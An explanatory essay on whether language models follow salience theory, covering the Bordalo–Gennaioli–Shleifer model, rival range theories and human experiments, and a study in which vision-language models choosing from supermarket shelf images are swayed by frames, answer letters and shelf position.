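# Do highlighted options and attributes sway language models the way salience theory says they sway people?

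## What salience theory says, and what highlighting changes

Salience theory, from behavioural economics, holds that people give too much weight to whatever stands out when they choose. Their choices can therefore change when something different stands out, even if the goods on offer stay the same. Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer set out the theory for gambles in 2012 and extended it to shopping a year later. *Salience and Consumer Choice* (2013) starts with two bottles of wine.

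A shopper in a wine shop is choosing between a French syrah at $20 and an Australian shiraz at $10. The shopper thinks the French wine is about 50% better, but it costs twice as much, so they buy the Australian one. Later, the same person sees both wines on a restaurant's list, each marked up by $40, so the French wine costs $60 and the Australian $50. The French wine still seems about 50% better but now costs only 20% more, and this time the shopper orders it.

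Salience theory says people switch because the price difference stands out in the shop and the quality difference stands out in the restaurant. Someone who simply weighed enjoyment against dollars would pay the extra $10 in both places or in neither, since the wine and the price gap are the same. Feeling poorer in the restaurant doesn't explain the switch either, because a person who feels poorer should spend less.

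An attribute is a dimension on which options differ, such as price or quality, and the choice set is the set of options on offer. Each attribute has a decision weight, which is how much it counts in the choice. If *a* is the value of an attribute and π is its weight, a good is worth the sum of π × *a* over all its attributes, with price counting as a negative. Researchers can't observe decision weights directly, so they infer them from how choices change when attributes change. For example, if a small price rise drives away many buyers, price has a large weight.

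Psychologists distinguish between "top-down" and "bottom-up" attention. Attention is top-down when a goal directs it, as when someone hunts for car keys in a messy drawer. It is bottom-up when something draws the eye regardless of the person's goal, like a red jacket in a room full of black tuxedos. In *Salience*, a review of the field, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022) use the word only for the bottom-up case, where something stands out and so draws attention, whether or not it matters to the decision. They cite a classic experiment by Treisman and Gelade, in which people found a red T among blue Ls almost at once, however many Ls there were. When the red T sat among blue Ts and red Ls, so that neither its colour nor its shape was unique, people had to search item by item. Economists had long allowed for limited attention, but mostly the top-down kind, where people ignore whatever is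 not worth the effort of noticing. Salience theory adds that a stimulus can draw attention away from a person's goal.

### How a language model chooses

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Its prompt might describe two products and ask which to buy. The model computes a score called a logit for every possible next word, or piece of a word, and converts these scores into probabilities. If the only possible answers are Left and Right, with logits *L* and *R*, the probability of Left is e^*L* / (e^*L* + e^*R*). The program then picks the most likely answer or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Many current models write out some reasoning first, so their answer also depends on that text.

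A lead of 1 in the logits gives Left a probability of about 73%, and a lead of 0.1 gives it about 52%. A change to the page can therefore move the probabilities a good deal without changing which answer is most likely, and a researcher who records only the top answer will miss the shift.

In the experiments in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), each prompt shows two product cards with prices, and the model answers Left or Right. One card may carry a cue, which is any added wording, mark or context that might shift the choice while price and specifications stay the same. Jev, one of the systems tested, received 24 queries for each pair of products at each price, with the cards swapping places. Jev has no temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, so its "choice rate" is largely the share of layouts in which it chooses a card. For a model that samples its answers,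 the same percentage also reflects random variation from sampling.

An agent is a language model that acts in steps towards a goal. A shopping agent, for example, searches a shop, opens pages, compares them and buys. Some agents read a page's text, while others work from screenshots using a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) treats such systems as economic agents facing the wine shopper's problem, with jam in place of wine, and describes their choices using one weight on quality and one on price.

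Most language models have a component called attention, which computes how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of the others. It shares a name with what psychologists study, but it does not necessarily favour options or attributes that stand out. Finding out whether a model gives these too much weight requires experiments on its choices.

### The salience function

Bordalo and colleagues define how much an attribute of a good stands out by comparing it with the same attribute of a reference good, an imaginary option with the average value of every attribute. If *a* is the attribute's value for the good and *ā* is its value for the reference good, the salience function σ(*a*, *ā*) measures how far *a* stands out from *ā*. They require this function to have three properties.

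The first is ordering, usually called contrast. Salience rises when either the value or the reference moves further from the other. On a list of $20 bottles, the price of a $60 bottle is more salient than the price of a $30 bottle would be.

Diminishing sensitivity means that salience falls when the value and the reference both rise by the same amount. It is based on Weber's law, the finding that people notice a given change less easily when the background is stronger, as with stars, which are visible only at night.

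Reflection is a more technical rule. Price enters the calculation as a negative number because paying is unpleasant, and reflection makes the salience ranking depend on the size of the numbers, not their sign. Without it, the theory could not treat prices and qualities alike.

Many functions have these properties. The one that the authors use most is

σ(*a*, *ā*) = |*a* − *ā*| / (|*a*| + |*ā*|).

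The numerator produces ordering and the denominator produces diminishing sensitivity. An example from Leonard Savage in 1954 shows how large the denominator's effect can be. He observed that a buyer might choose a $17,500 car with a radio over a $17,000 car without one, yet refuse to buy the same radio separately for $500. When the choice is between buying the radio separately and not buying it, its $500 price is compared with an average of $250, and its salience is 0.33. When the radio is included in the car, the $17,500 price is compared with an average of $17,250, and the salience is 0.007.

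The two properties can conflict. When the price of an expensive bottle rises, it moves further from the average, which makes it more salient, but it also raises the average, which makes all price differences less salient. To settle such cases, the authors assume that σ is homogeneous of degree zero, meaning that multiplying both numbers by the same factor leaves salience unchanged. Salience then depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so quoting prices in cents instead of dollars doesn't change it.

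This assumption is stronger than diminishing sensitivity, as the restaurant example shows. A flat mark-up of $40 makes price less salient, while tripling both shop prices, to $60 and $30, would leave its salience unchanged. Adding a small constant to the formula's denominator would keep diminishing sensitivity, but tripling the prices would then change the salience of price. An experiment that only adds a fixed sum to every price can't distinguish the formula with the constant from the one without it.

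In salience theory, the chooser then ranks each good's attributes by salience and discounts the less salient ones by a factor δ between 0 and 1. If two attributes are equally important, the more salient one gets a weight of 1/(1 + δ) and the other gets δ/(1 + δ), whereas an undistorted chooser would give each a half. At δ = 1 salience has no effect, and as δ approaches 0 nearly all the weight goes to the most salient attribute.

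### The two wines in numbers

Suppose the French wine has a quality of 30 and the Australian 20, in dollars' worth of enjoyment. A buyer unaffected by salience gets a surplus of 10 from either bottle at shop prices and −30 from either at restaurant prices. That buyer is indifferent in both places, so any preference between the bottles comes from salience.

The reference quality is 25 in both places. The reference price is $15 in the shop and $55 in the restaurant, if prices are what the customer expected. Taking δ = 0.7 for illustration, and dropping the common factor 1/(1 + δ), which cannot affect the comparison, gives these values:

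| Wine | Salience of quality | Salience of price | Value to the chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, shop ($20) | 0.091 | 0.143 | 0.7 × 30 − 20 = 1 |
| Australian, shop ($10) | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0.7 × 20 − 10 = 4 |
| French, restaurant ($60) | 0.091 | 0.043 | 30 − 0.7 × 60 = −12 |
| Australian, restaurant ($50) | 0.111 | 0.048 | 20 − 0.7 × 50 = −15 |

In the shop, price is the more salient attribute for both wines, so quality is discounted and the Australian wine wins with a value of 4 against 1. In the restaurant, quality is more salient, so price is discounted and the French wine wins with −12 against −15. Both restaurant values are negative, so on these numbers the diner would prefer to order no wine, but the example leaves out that option. Any δ below 1, not just 0.7, gives the same two winners.

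With a homogeneous salience function, the chooser notices the advantage of whichever wine has the higher ratio of quality to price. In the shop, the Australian wine has 2 units of quality per dollar and the French 1.5. In the restaurant, the French has 0.5 and the Australian 0.4. The ratios cross at a mark-up of exactly $10, where both equal 1. The chooser's weights jump at that point instead of shifting gradually, which is slightly awkward. Bordalo and colleagues accept the jump to keep the algebra simple, and they also offer a smooth version in which they say their results still hold.

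The wines don't have to be exactly tied for salience to change the choice, but they do have to be close. With a $10 price gap and δ = 0.7, the salient attribute determines the choice only if the French wine is worth between $7 and about $14 more than the Australian. Below that range, the buyer chooses the Australian wine even when quality is salient, and above it, the buyer chooses the French wine even when price is salient. Likewise, in any experiment on a language model, a null result is weak evidence about salience if the model already strongly prefers one product.

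Adding a third bottle can also change the result. If the shop stocks a wine of quality 30 at $30, no one should buy it, because the French wine is just as good and costs $20. But it raises the average price to $20, the same as the French wine's price, so the salience of that price drops from 0.143 to zero. Quality becomes the French wine's salient attribute, and the wine's value rises to 30 − 0.7 × 20 = 16, while the Australian wine's stays at 4. Economists call the third bottle a decoy, an added option that people rarely choose but that changes the choice between the others.

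### Contrast, surprise and prominence

In their later review, Bordalo and colleagues name surprise and prominence as sources of salience, in addition to contrast between the goods on offer.

Surprise is contrast with what a person remembers. The 2013 paper already included a version of this, in which the reference good depends on expected prices as well as actual ones. Suppose the diner expects the French wine to cost $60 and the Australian $50, but finds them listed at $80 and $70. The reference price is $65, halfway between the average expected price and the average actual one. The salience of the French wine's price rises to 0.103, which exceeds the 0.091 for its quality, so the diner switches to the Australian bottle. In this example, the switch requires an unexpected increase of more than $15. A diner who had expected the higher prices would not have switched.

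It is unclear what should serve as memory for a language model. The model has never paid for wine, but its training text contains many wine prices, and a prompt may show other prices before the question. For laboratory subjects with no relevant experience, Bordalo and colleagues assume that expectations play no role and that the choice set alone determines the reference good. This is a natural starting assumption for experiments on models too, but it may not hold.

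Contrast and surprise both come from comparing one value with another, whereas prominence depends on how visibly a page displays an attribute or how easily the attribute comes to mind. The standard example is American sales tax, which shops add at the till. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers tend to neglect the tax in the aisle, where the price tag doesn't show it, even though they report the rate correctly when asked.

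The review puts this into the formula by dividing attributes into those the chooser can see and those the chooser must recall:

value = Σ (visible) *w* π *a* + Σ (hidden) *r* *w̃* π *aⁿ*

In the first sum, π is the ordinary decision weight and *w* is the distortion from contrast and surprise. In the second, *r* is the probability that the hidden attribute comes to mind, *aⁿ* is its normal value as the chooser remembers it, and *w̃* is a distortion from contrast alone, since an unseen value can't surprise anyone. Suppose a shop charges $8 for delivery and mentions it only at the checkout. If half the shoppers think of the fee while choosing, and salience has no other effect, it counts as $4 on average. Printing it beside the price would make it count as the full $8, or more if it surprised them.

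In this equation, an attribute is either visible or hidden. Much highlighting leaves both the price and the quality rating visible but puts one of them in bold red. A later model from the same group, presented in *How People Use Statistics* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2025), handles that case better. It deals with judgments of probability and defines salience as the sum of contrast, prominence and a random term that varies between people. Contrast is again a difference divided by a total. Prominence is separate, so a change of wording can raise it without changing any of the numbers.

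In their experiments, people who compared the coin sequences *ththht* and *hhhhhh* gave the all-heads sequence 35% of the combined likelihood on average, though a fair coin makes the two equally likely. The researchers attribute the mistake to people's attention to the share of heads, which makes one sequence look typical and the other very unusual. When they described the same sequences by the individual flips that differed, fewer people made the mistake, and measured attention to the share of heads also fell.

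The 2025 model also includes a form of interference. The prominence of whatever a person attends to is the average over the features in view, so emphasizing one feature adds less when another already has the person's attention. Printing a whole page in bold should therefore have little effect.

The 2025 model's weak point is that it does not derive prominence from anything. It treats prominence as a hidden quantity that a researcher must recover from measured attention, and it does not specify in advance how much prominence red ink adds. Almost any shift towards a highlighted attribute, whatever its size, therefore fits the theory, whereas contrast and diminishing sensitivity predict shifts in particular directions for particular sets of prices. *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap by proposing that context first determines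 which remembered category a problem belongs to, such as buying or consuming, and that the category then sets the weights on price and quality.

### What highlighting changes

Highlighting means changing how an option or an attribute appears, by colour, frame, size or emphasis, without changing its value. If the restaurant prints the $60 in red, the average price is still $55 and the gap is still $5, so the salience function still returns 0.043. If the red ink affects the choice, it does so through prominence, and the result doesn't test whether contrast or diminishing sensitivity holds.

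These are easy to confuse because "salient" describes both a red price and an unusually high one. The authors acknowledge that using one word for neglected taxes and large lottery prizes may seem confusing, but they defend it because all these things attract attention in the same involuntary way. That is a reasonable assumption about people, supported by a good deal of research on vision and memory, but nobody has established a common cause in language models. A model could respond to bold type because its training text uses bold for important things, and respond to prices through an entirely different mechanism, or by plain subtraction.

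Some changes that look like highlighting also change the values being compared. A crossed-out "was $90" beside a price of $60, for example, adds another price to the comparison. In the 2013 model, a false regular price works much like the decoy and lets a shop charge up to 1/δ times what the good is worth to the buyer, or about 43% more than that worth at δ = 0.7. A result with crossed-out prices therefore combines the effects of contrast and surprise with those of prominence, and a language model might also treat the old price as genuine evidence of quality.

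The formulas above assign weights to attributes, but a highlight can also apply to a whole option. A gold frame around the whole French entry, or a badge on its product card, draws attention to that option and leaves its price and quality equally visible. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2021), in *Salience*, the working-paper version of the review, acknowledge that this needs a further model, in which prominence affects which options a person considers at all. They cite work by Li and Camerer, who found that people more often choose goods in positions that a model of vision predicts will attract the gaze, even when those goods are worse. Prominence therefore does affect people's choices, but the salience function does not predict this effect. If a language model picks the framed product more often, that is evidence of a highlighting effect, but only weak evidence for salience theory.

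According to the same working paper, a proper test needs separate measures of contrast, surprise and prominence, and of how strongly choices respond to each. To measure prominence, the researcher has to know what the chooser sees, which the authors call a tough requirement with human shoppers. This is easier with a language model because the researcher has the exact prompt or screenshot, but the researcher still has to work out what stands out to the model. Maps that predict where people will look are based on human vision and may not predict this. In a text-only prompt, red type may be lost entirely, and bold may appear as asterisks around the text.

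"Do models follow the theory?" is therefore several questions. On the wine list they would call for different changes:

| Change to the list | What stays fixed | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Print all prices in bold red | Every price and quality | Prominence of an attribute |
| Draw a frame around the French wine | Every price and quality | Prominence of an option |
| Add a third wine of quality 30 at $30 | The two original wines | Contrast |
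| Add $40 to every price | The $10 gap | Diminishing sensitivity |
| Present the wine as a treat or as a staple | Every price and quality | Whether context shifts the weights |

The table leaves out a test that only raises the price of one wine, because any sensible chooser buys less of a wine whose price has gone up. The contrast test therefore has to change the reference good and keep the two original wines the same.

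The answers can differ. A model might choose whichever option has a frame around it and still treat a $10 saving the same at $20 and at $60, or it might ignore frames and still reproduce the wine shopper's reversal. That reversal would not be enough to confirm Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer's theory, because other economists explain the influence of attribute values differently. In Kőszegi and Szeidl's focusing theory, an attribute gains weight when the options differ more widely on it, while in Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein's theory of relative thinking, it loses weight.

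## Rival theories and the human experiments that separate them

In both focusing and relative thinking, an attribute's weight depends only on its range, Δ, which is the gap between its highest and lowest values among the options. If three bottles cost $10, $20 and $30, the price range is $20. Both theories measure ranges in utility, so a dollar of price and a dollar's worth of quality count equally toward their ranges. The chooser then adds up the weighted attributes, as in salience theory.

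In focusing theory, the weight *g*(Δ) rises with the range. Kőszegi and Szeidl, who proposed the theory in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice* (2013), give the example of someone comparing life in California and the Midwest. The two places differ most in climate, so the person thinks mainly about climate and overrates California.

In relative thinking, the weight *w*(Δ) on an attribute falls as the attribute's range, Δ, grows. *A Model of Relative Thinking* (Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2019) gives the example of a person choosing between jobs. A $5,000 difference in salary seems larger when the jobs pay between $108,000 and $113,000 than when they pay between $68,000 and $153,000. The theory also requires *w*(Δ) × Δ to rise with Δ. Otherwise a person might give up a large gain on one attribute for a small gain on another, just because the large gain had widened the range.

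A single formula can represent both focusing and relative thinking. In his lecture slides *Choice Set Effects*, Dean (2022) weights each attribute by Δ^γ, where Δ is the attribute's range. A positive γ gives focusing, and a γ between −1 and 0 gives relative thinking. When γ is zero, the range has no effect on the weight. If an attribute's range quadruples, its weight doubles at γ = 0.5 and halves at γ = −0.5.

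Salience theory, unlike both range theories, uses an attribute's average value instead of its range. Its weights can also differ between options, as Kőszegi and Szeidl point out. Price can be salient for the Australian wine while quality is salient for the French one. In the range theories, price has the same weight for both wines.

### Adding a third bottle

At shop prices, the French wine has quality 30 and costs $20, while the Australian has quality 20 and costs $10. Quality and price both have a range of 10, so either range theory weights them equally and predicts a tie. Salience theory predicts that the shopper buys the Australian.

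Somerville (2022) proved, in the supplement to *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, that neither of the two range theories, focusing and relative thinking, ever changes the choice between two goods that differ only in price and quality. With only two goods, the range on each attribute is the difference between them, and weighting it never makes a smaller difference count for more than a larger one. An experiment that shows a language model two such product cards can therefore test salience theory, but it can't distinguish focusing from relative thinking.

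The decoy is a third bottle that is as good as the French wine but costs more. Adding it widens the price range without changing the quality range.

| Bottles on offer | Price range | Focusing | Relative thinking | Salience theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French and Australian only | $10 | Tie | Tie | Australian |
| With a third bottle at $30 | $20 | Australian | French | French |
| With a third bottle at $60 | $50 | Australian | French | Australian |

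With the third bottle at $30, the price range is twice the quality range. At γ = 0.5, price gets about 1.41 times the weight of quality, so the French wine is worth 30 − 1.41 × 20 = 1.7 and the Australian 5.9. At γ = −0.5, price gets 0.71 times the weight of quality, so the French wine is worth more, at 15.9 against 12.9. Salience theory also predicts a preference for the French wine, because its price now equals the average.

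If the third bottle costs $60, the average price rises to $30. The French wine's $20 is then well below average, so price is again the salient attribute of both original wines and the $10 saving determines the choice. With the usual salience function, the third bottle helps the French wine only if it costs between about $23 and $37.50. Relative thinking predicts no such upper limit, so a test with only a moderately expensive decoy might not distinguish it from salience.

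Focusing makes the prediction in the table only if the shopper seriously considers the $60 bottle. Kőszegi and Szeidl allow for people to dismiss very bad options before weighing anything, and dismissed options don't affect the range. If the shopper dismisses the $60 bottle, focusing predicts no change. This exception is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless the researcher can establish which options the chooser considered.

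If the two bottles are the only options, neither range theory predicts the shopper's switch to the French wine in the restaurant, because the price gap is the same as in the shop. But suppose "no wine" counts as an option with zero quality and zero price. The quality range is then 30 in both places, while the price range is $20 in the shop and $60 in the restaurant. Relative thinking gives price more weight than quality in the shop and less in the restaurant, so it predicts the same switch as salience theory. Focusing predicts the opposite switch.

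### Evidence for relative thinking

Somerville's laboratory experiment used 20 products, each in a better and a cheaper version: 300 chocolate truffles or 100, $80 of Uber credit or $40, Ray-Ban sunglasses or an unknown brand. Participants first stated the most they would pay for products. A random draw set the price, and they bought only if it was below their stated maximum, so they had a reason to be truthful. About one in five participants won $80 and could have one of their decisions turned into a real purchase.

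Later, participants saw the two versions at various prices and could also buy nothing. Somerville sometimes priced the better version above what it was worth to the participant, leaving a choice between the cheaper version and no purchase. Raising the better version's price further should not affect an ordinary shopper's choice. But it widens the price range, so a relative thinker should be more willing to buy the cheaper version and a focuser less willing.

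Suppose someone values the large box of truffles at $60 and the small one at $25. A relative thinker with γ = −0.5 will pay up to $27 for the small box if the large one costs $70, and up to about $32 if the large one costs $100. For a focuser with γ = 0.5, the same price increase lowers the limit from about $23 to $19. Salience theory predicts no change with these numbers, because price is the small box's more salient attribute in both cases.

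Somerville found that price increases that widened the range of prices led to more purchases, as relative thinking predicts. He estimated that adding a seemingly irrelevant option would lead the average participant to pay around 17% more. This is good evidence because the goods were ordinary, the purchases could be real, and under standard theory a price rise can't increase the total number of purchases.

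Bushong and colleagues had already found an effect in the same direction in their own experiments. In one, they asked people to imagine buying a phone for $500 after half an hour in the shop. Some had expected a price between $490 and $510 and a trip of 5 to 55 minutes, while others had expected $190 to $810 and 15 to 45 minutes. Those who had expected the narrower price range were more willing to fill out a 15-minute survey to save $5. Everyone faced the same price and had spent the same time, so the ranges came from expectations.

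### Evidence for focusing

Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström (2021), in *Differences Attract*, found the opposite. Their participants chose between streams of payments, and each payment date counted as an attribute. If option A's main advantage was a large payment in March, for example, more people chose A after the researchers added options that widened the range of March payments. The effect was weaker when participants saw the payments as numbers instead of graphs, and also when they had to wait before answering.

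A text prompt presents payments to a language model as numbers, the format in which people show less focusing. If a model shows no focusing in such a prompt, the format may be the reason. Researchers could show a vision-language model the same payments as a bar chart, which would be closer to the condition that produced the larger effect in people.

Focusing also predicts a preference for concentrated advantages. If one option is better by 5 on a single attribute and another is better by 2 and by 3 on two others, a focuser chooses the first and a relative thinker chooses the second, even though the totals are equal. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues (2022) tested this by offering people a bonus paid all at once for work spread over several days. People agreed to too much work, and concentration raised their willingness to work by 22.4% beyond what standard discounting could explain.

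### Does complexity explain the disagreement?

Bushong and colleagues suggested that each theory could be right about different choices. When a choice involves many attributes, people may attend only to those with large ranges, which looks like focusing. With only two attributes, people can attend to both and may judge each difference against that attribute's range, which is relative thinking.

Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, tested this idea on 1,603 people recruited online. Each person ranked four work contracts and had a 10% chance of having to carry one out. Two of the contracts were the same for everyone. One paid £2.20 for counting symbols in 9 images, and the other paid £2.70 for 12. In a pilot with 300 people, 48.5% preferred the 9-image contract, so the choice was close enough for a small influence to show.

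The other two contracts widened the range of either pay or effort. In the "wide money" version, they offered £4.80 for 9 images and £0.10 for 12. In the "wide effort" version, they offered £2.70 for 1 image and £2.20 for 20. They average £2.45 and 10.5 images in both versions, so salience theory predicts no difference between the versions. Focusing predicts that more people will prefer the lighter contract when the effort range is wide, and relative thinking predicts that fewer will.

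The researchers made the choice more complex by adding two further tasks to every contract, translating numbers into letters and waiting. They later reran the simple version with a £0.50 bonus for answering within 30 seconds.

| Version | Preferred lighter contract, wide effort | Preferred lighter contract, wide money | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attributes | 48.1% | 47.3% | 0.9 |
| Four attributes | 43.4% | 30.5% | 12.9 |
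| Two attributes, time pressure | 59.1% | 49.6% | 9.5 |

The results supported half of the hypothesis, because focusing appeared in the complex choices but relative thinking did not appear in the simple ones, where the gap was close to zero and slightly in the direction of focusing. Time pressure also produced focusing, but the evidence that it changed the result of the simple version is weaker (*p* = 0.08) than the evidence that complexity did (*p* = 0.01).

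The null result is awkward because the simple version closely followed an experiment by Bushong and colleagues that found a relative-thinking effect of 10.8 points. Bondi and colleagues used easier tasks and recruited from a different site. Bushong and colleagues' participants also answered faster, in a median of 19 seconds against 35, which might suggest that they were under more mental strain. But Bondi and colleagues' own participants moved towards focusing when put under strain. Bondi and colleagues couldn't explain the discrepancy, and they accept that the two samples may simply have contained different kinds of people.

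A gap near zero also doesn't prove that ranges had no effect on anyone. Bondi and colleagues showed each person only one version, because the first set of contracts might influence how the person judged the second. The gap therefore measures the share of people who would switch in the focusing direction minus the share who would switch in the other, and equal shares would cancel out. A researcher can show a language model both versions in separate sessions that share no memory, and see directly whether the same model switches.

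The four-attribute result supports salience theory's general idea that large differences attract attention, but it contradicts the theory's formula, which predicts no effect when the averages stay the same. A salience theorist could reasonably reply that the range measures contrast better than the distance from the average does, but a theory using the range would be a different theory.

The range doesn't fully explain people's choices either. In *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, Daviet and Webb (2019) placed an extra decoy inside the existing range. Neither range theory predicts that this will change the relative popularity of the other options, but the share of people choosing the target, the option a decoy usually helps, fell significantly.

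### Lotteries and event-splitting

Salience theory has done badly in tests on gambles, its original setting. Here the possible outcomes of chance take the place of attributes. If one spin of a wheel of fortune decides two lotteries, each section of the wheel has one payoff under each lottery. The theory predicts that people give extra weight to the salient sections, which are those where the two payoffs differ greatly.

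This gives an explanation of the Allais paradox, a well-known inconsistency in people's choices. Suppose lotteries A and B each have a 66% chance of paying the same common amount. A also has a 33% chance of paying 125 and a 1% chance of paying nothing, while B has a 34% chance of paying 120. When the common amount is 120, B is a sure thing and people tend to choose it. When the common amount is zero, they tend to choose A. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, doesn't allow this switch, because the common amount adds the same expected utility to both lotteries.

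According to salience theory, the 1% chance of getting nothing instead of 120 stands out when B is certain. When the common amount is zero and the lotteries are independent, the chance that A pays 125 while B pays nothing stands out instead. If a single wheel decides both lotteries and the 66% sections coincide, that combination can't occur, so the paradox should disappear. This changes only the correlation between the lotteries and leaves the chance of each prize the same. Few other theories predict that the correlation will matter, so this is a sharp test of salience theory.

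Several experiments seemed to confirm the prediction, but their displays changed along with the correlation. The 33% chance of winning 125 fits in one column of the participants' table when the 66% sections coincide, but takes up two columns, of about 11% and 22%, when the lotteries are independent. Showing one outcome as two is called event-splitting. If people give more weight to a prize they see twice, they will move towards A for a reason unrelated to salience theory.

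Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, separated the two explanations in an experiment with 296 students in Beijing. About half saw the usual displays of three or four columns. The others always saw five columns, with the same probabilities at the top whatever the correlation. With the usual displays, making the lotteries independent greatly increased the Allais pattern for all three sets of payoffs. With five columns, the pattern rose from about 16% to 27% for one set, hardly changed for another, and fell from about 16% to 3% for the last. Across all three sets, the estimated effect of correlation was −1.4 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero, while event-splitting added 34 points.

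Loewenfeld and Zheng also repeated an experiment by Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster (2020), who had used pairs of lotteries with the same average payoff and variance. One lottery in each pair offered a small chance of an unusually high payoff, and the other a small chance of an unusually low one. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster had found that changing the correlation between the two lotteries' payoffs from positive to negative drew people towards the lottery with the high payoff, as salience theory predicts. Loewenfeld and Zheng found the reverse with the original display, where the share of people choosing that lottery fell from 56% to 42% for the more symmetric pairs. When they held the number of columns constant, the share for these pairs did not change significantly.

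This failure to replicate would be a reason to doubt Loewenfeld and Zheng's experiment if there were no other replications. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster responded with one in 2021, and Christoph Ostermair independently ran another. Loewenfeld and Zheng report that both studies reproduced the original result with the original display. But once they controlled for event-splitting, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster found no consistent effect of correlation, and Ostermair found a significant effect in the wrong direction. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's reply therefore supported the original observation but not its explanation.

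In *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026), Loewenfeld and Zheng used a new task to sort people by how they respond to correlation. Most didn't respond to it, and the minority who did pushed the overall result in the opposite direction from the one salience theory predicts.

Salience theory still has some support from experiments that don't depend on correlation. In *Testing for Salience Effects in Choices under Risk*, Nielsen, Sebald and Sorensen (2025) asked people to divide money between a risky and a safe investment. They varied an apparent payoff ratio while keeping the economic consequences the same, and report results strongly in line with salience theory. So the contrast between the numbers people see may affect risky choices even if the correlation between lotteries doesn't.

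Event-splitting is itself a presentation effect, and it can be large. In a 400-person experiment reported in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, Guhling and Römeis (2026) split the column that favoured the safer of two options. The first split raised that option's share by about 19.5 percentage points, a second added 6 or 7, and further splits added little. Moving part of the split column to the far right of the table reduced the effect by about 9 points.

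Splitting doesn't always have this effect. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) discusses an experiment by Bernheim and Sprenger in which people put a cash value on a lottery. Showing a 60% chance of a prize as two 30% chances of the same prize left their valuations essentially unchanged. The results may differ because these participants valued a single lottery, while Guhling and Römeis's compared two in a table.

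### Which people should a model resemble?

These disagreements make salience theory an uncertain standard for judging whether a language model chooses as people do. A model that moves towards the French wine when a $60 bottle joins the list departs from salience theory but resembles Somerville's shoppers. A model that ignores the price range resembles Bondi and colleagues' participants in the simple version. Neither result would show that the model chooses differently from people.

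Comparing models with people therefore requires human data from a similar task, with the same number of attributes and the same format. A model that reads about two attributes in plain text shouldn't be compared with people who studied graphs or ranked four-part contracts under different incentives. It is better to give people and models the same product list. The list should mention each feature equally often in every condition, because otherwise a model that responds to repetition could appear to respond to contrast, as the lottery players did.

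## Prominence: what highlighting alone does to model choices

The simplest test of highlighting is to draw a frame around one option. Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, ran this kind of test with ShelfSight, a set of computer-made pictures of supermarket shelves. Each picture shows a shelf unit holding 12 products of one kind, such as soft drinks. They asked vision-language models which product the shopper would put in the basket.

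The unit has four shelves with three products on each, and every product is labelled with a letter from A to L so the model can answer with one letter. If a model picks the cola at the top left, labelled A, the reason may be the product, its position or its letter. To separate these explanations, Kim and colleagues used 12 arrangements that put each product in every position once. They also ordered the letters from top left to bottom right, in reverse, and at random.

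They then gave each option a score with three parts:

score = letter effect + position effect + product effect

The scores become probabilities the same way a language model's logits do, so adding 1 to an option's score multiplies the odds of choosing it by about 2.7.

### A yellow frame on the shelf

To test highlighting, the researchers took a product in the middle of the second or third shelf and gave it a yellow frame, a red "SALE" ribbon or a pack about 30% larger. They compared each picture with one showing the same product without the highlight. The product kept its letter and position, so neither could explain a difference in choices.

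In the three commercial models, Qwen3.8-Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the frame multiplied the product's share of choices by 4.4 to 5.8. A product that started with an even share of one in twelve (about 8%) would end up with 37% to 48%.

The other changes had smaller effects. The ribbon had a clear effect only in GPT-6 Luna, where it multiplied the share by 2.4 (95% interval 1.2 to 5.9), and the larger pack only in Qwen3.8-Flash, where the factor was 1.4. But the test could easily have missed moderate effects in the other models. It used 48 shelves for each change, and two of the models gave only one answer per shelf, so each would pick a given product only about four times if it chose evenly among the products.

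The "SALE" ribbon and the larger pack do more than highlight a product, because the ribbon suggests a lower price and the larger pack suggests more of the product. The frame suggests neither, though a model might take it as a message about which product to choose.

Apart from the frame, the models also had little reason to choose one product over another. The shelves in this test showed no prices, and the prompt asked for something like "a soft drink", which any of the 12 products would satisfy. In a separate test without frames, the prompt described a need that only one product met, such as checking for a fever, and the commercial models picked the right product on 90% to 96% of shelves. Nobody has repeated that test with a frame around a wrong product to see whether the models would still pick the right one.

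Striking pack designs explained almost none of the difference that product photos made to models' preferences. Kim and colleagues scored the packs with spectral residual saliency, an algorithm that finds the parts of a picture that break its overall pattern. The photos did matter, since the models' preferences on photo shelves correlated at only 0.56 to 0.60 with their preferences from a text list of the same products. But the correlations between the saliency scores and this difference in preferences ranged from −0.05 to 0.20, so saliency accounted for at most 4% of the variation.

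So there is little evidence that the models generally favor vivid packs, with the frame as just an extreme case. The evidence isn't conclusive, because ordinary packs may differ too little from one another, and an algorithm of this kind may miss the features that stand out to a model.

### The letter A and the top of the picture

The models also responded strongly to letters and positions, which nobody had meant as highlighting. The table shows how much each one multiplied the odds of a choice.

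| Chooser | Letter A, against an average letter | Top shelf, against bottom shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| People choosing from shelf photographs | not measured | 1.1 |

These effects multiply. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a product on the top shelf with the letter A has about 11 times the odds of the same product on the bottom shelf with an average letter. For comparison, a frame that raises a product's share from an even split to 37–48% multiplies its odds by about 6 to 10. So in GPT-6 Luna, a small letter A has about as large an effect as a yellow frame.

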